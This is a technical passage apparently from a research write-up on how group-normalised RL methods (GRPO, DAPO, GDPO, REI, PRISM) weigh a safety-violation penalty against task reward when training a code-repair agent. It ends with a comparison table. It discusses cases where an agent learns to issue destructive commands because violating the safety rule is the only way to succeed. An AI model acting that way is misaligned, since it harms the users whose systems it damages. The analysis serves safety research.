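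The remedy works only if the filter uses task outcomes instead of total scores, and software differs in which it uses. nano-verl lets the user choose either, while NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL* describes a filter that keeps any group with a nonzero standard deviation. The formula in the scaling study keeps a group if its mean reward is strictly between 0 and 1. Applied to S at λ = 0.5, that condition drops the all-fail group (mean −0.06) but keeps an all-success group with one violator (mean 0.94).

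*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes DAPO's filter for narrowing training to tasks of medium difficulty, and instead samples more attempts on hard tasks. At a 5 percent success rate, increasing the group from eight attempts to 64 raises the chance of at least one success from 34 to 96 percent. This restores λ's effect without discarding tasks, but running eight times as many attempts on long agent tasks takes a lot more compute.

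### Scaling the penalty to the group's spread

Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *REI*, resize a penalty before normalization. They train a model to propose improvements to software, and found that it drifted toward a few families of ideas that tend to score well. Their correction subtracts β · s(G) · φ from each idea's reward, where s(G) is the standard deviation of the raw rewards in the group, φ measures how far the idea's family scores above average on a fixed reference set, and β sets the strength. A safety version would replace φ with the cost C:

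S = R − βσ_R · C

The price of a violation, βσ_R/σ_S, then stays within fixed limits. The standard deviation of a difference lies between the difference and the sum of the two standard deviations, so for βσ_C below 1, σ_S lies between σ_R(1 − βσ_C) and σ_R(1 + βσ_C). Dividing by these limits cancels σ_R:

β / (1 + βσ_C) ≤ price ≤ β / (1 − βσ_C)

Because σ_C is at most 0.5 when C is 0 or 1, the penalty's effective weight at β = 0.5 is between 0.40 and 0.67 in any group with mixed outcomes. Under GRPO with λ = 0.5, it ranges from 0.67 to 3.02 in groups of eight. In the example mixed group, the new method gives an effective weight of 0.53 at β = 0.5 and 0.05 at β = 0.05. If the trainer divides by the raw spread σ_R instead of σ_S, as Zou and colleagues do in their theorem, the effective weight is exactly β.

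In the all-fail group, σ_R is zero, so the penalty vanishes and the model learns nothing about safety from that group. Outcome filtering has the same drawback, but this rule needs no extra sampling. With a graded task reward, the rule has another advantage over filtering, because the penalty shrinks when the differences in reward are small and so cannot outweigh them.

The penalty's weight stays stable because the number of successes that one violation cancels can vary. That number is βσ_R, where σ_R is the standard deviation of task reward within the group. At β = 0.5, it is 0.25 in the mixed group and 0.17 when only one attempt in eight succeeds. When violating is the only way to succeed, successful attempts keep their full positive advantage at any β below 2.

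Zou and colleagues also exempt the highest-scoring idea in each family from the correction, to preserve the family's best representative. A safety version would have to drop this exemption, because a lone violator would automatically be the highest-scoring violator and so would never be penalized.

When the penalty depends on the group, one attempt can change its groupmates' rewards. Gao and colleagues show that subtracting the group mean then gives that attempt credit for lowering them. Suppose seven attempts fail, one of them with a violation, and the eighth succeeds. The success makes σ_R positive, so at β = 0.5 the violating attempt receives a penalty of 0.17. By their formula, the success gains a seventh of that amount, 0.02, which is negligible next to its own reward of 1.

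### Separate policies for separate rewards

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) combines policies instead of adding rewards. Its method, PRISM, trains one policy for each reward and one shared negative policy that learns what failure on any reward looks like. Every policy is the same language model with a different learned prefix. To choose a token, PRISM takes a weighted sum of the reward policies' logits (the raw scores behind the token probabilities) and subtracts the negative policy's weighted logits.

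For the repair agent, one policy would learn from the hidden test and another from the safety cost. The safety policy normalizes only C, so task outcomes cannot affect how strongly it penalizes a violation. PRISM passes each advantage through an S-shaped function that limits its size. With one violator in eight, this reduces the gap between the violator's advantage and the others' from the usual 3.02 to 0.53, in both the mixed group and the all-fail group and at any penalty weight.

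The designer's weight acts later, on the odds of each token. Suppose the task policy makes a destructive command ten times as likely as a safe one, and the safety policy makes it a hundredth as likely. Leaving out the negative policy, equal weights of 0.5 give odds of √(10 × 0.01) = 0.32, or a 24 percent chance of the destructive command. Weights of 0.75 on the task and 0.25 on safety raise the chance to 64 percent. The designer can change this balance after training, but the weights no longer set how many task successes offset one violation, so someone would have to measure the violation rate at each setting.

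Computation and memory grow with the number of policies, so the repair agent would need three times as much of both to generate each token. On science questions, with rewards for accuracy and format, PRISM beat the best competing method by 17.8 points on a 1.5-billion-parameter model but by only 0.6 on a 3-billion-parameter model. It also ranked first among reinforcement-learning methods on chat benchmarks for helpfulness and safety, but an agent with tools is a harder test than chat because one badly weighted token can start a deletion. Liang and colleagues' formula for GDPO normalizes the combined advantage within each group a second time instead of across the batch, so their GDPO baseline may differ from the published method.

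### The rules side by side

The table shows how much a violation is penalized at a weight of 0.5 and then at 0.05. The calculations for rows with a batch-wide step assume equal numbers of the two example groups.

| Rule | Price, mixed group | Price, all-fail group | Does λ survive in same-outcome groups? | Statistics needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint normalization (GRPO) | 1.08, 0.10 | 3.02, 3.02 | No | Group mean and σ of S |
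| Separate normalization | 1.51, 0.15 | 1.51, 0.15 | Yes | Group mean and σ of R and of C |
| Separate, then batch-wide (GDPO) | 2.02, 0.22 | 2.02, 0.22 | Yes, if other groups have mixed outcomes | The same, plus σ of the combined advantages in the batch |
| Weighted common divisor (DVAO) | 0.75, 0.10 | 3.02, 3.02 | No | Group mean and σ of R and of C |
| Learned λ with separate normalization | 3.02 × current λ | 3.02 × current λ | Yes | Group mean and σ of R and of C, plus the batch's violation rate |
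| Safety veto with ranks | Violator's advantage set to −λ | Violator's advantage set to −λ | Yes | Ranks of the clean attempts |
| Fixed divisors | λ / fixed σ of C | λ / fixed σ of C | Yes | Group means, plus σ of R and of C estimated before training |
| Mean-centring only (Dr. GRPO) | 0.50, 0.05 | 0.50, 0.05 | Yes | Group mean of S |
| GRPO with tasks selected by spread (IS-GRPO) | 1.08, 0.10 | 3.02, 3.02, but selected less often | On average | Group mean and σ of S, plus a running σ of S for each task |
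| Batch-wide scaling (REINFORCE++ with group mean) | 1.44, 0.14 | 1.44, 0.14 | Yes, if other groups have mixed outcomes | Group mean of S, plus σ of centred S in the batch |
| GRPO with outcome filtering (DAPO) | 1.08, 0.10 | No update | No, the group is gone | Group mean and σ of S, plus task outcomes |
| Spread-scaled penalty (weight β) | 0.53, 0.05 | 0, 0 | No, the penalty is zero | Group σ of R, then mean and σ of S |
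| Separate policies (PRISM) | 0.53, 0.53 in the safety policy | 0.53, 0.53 in the safety policy | Yes, when choosing tokens | Group mean and σ of each reward |
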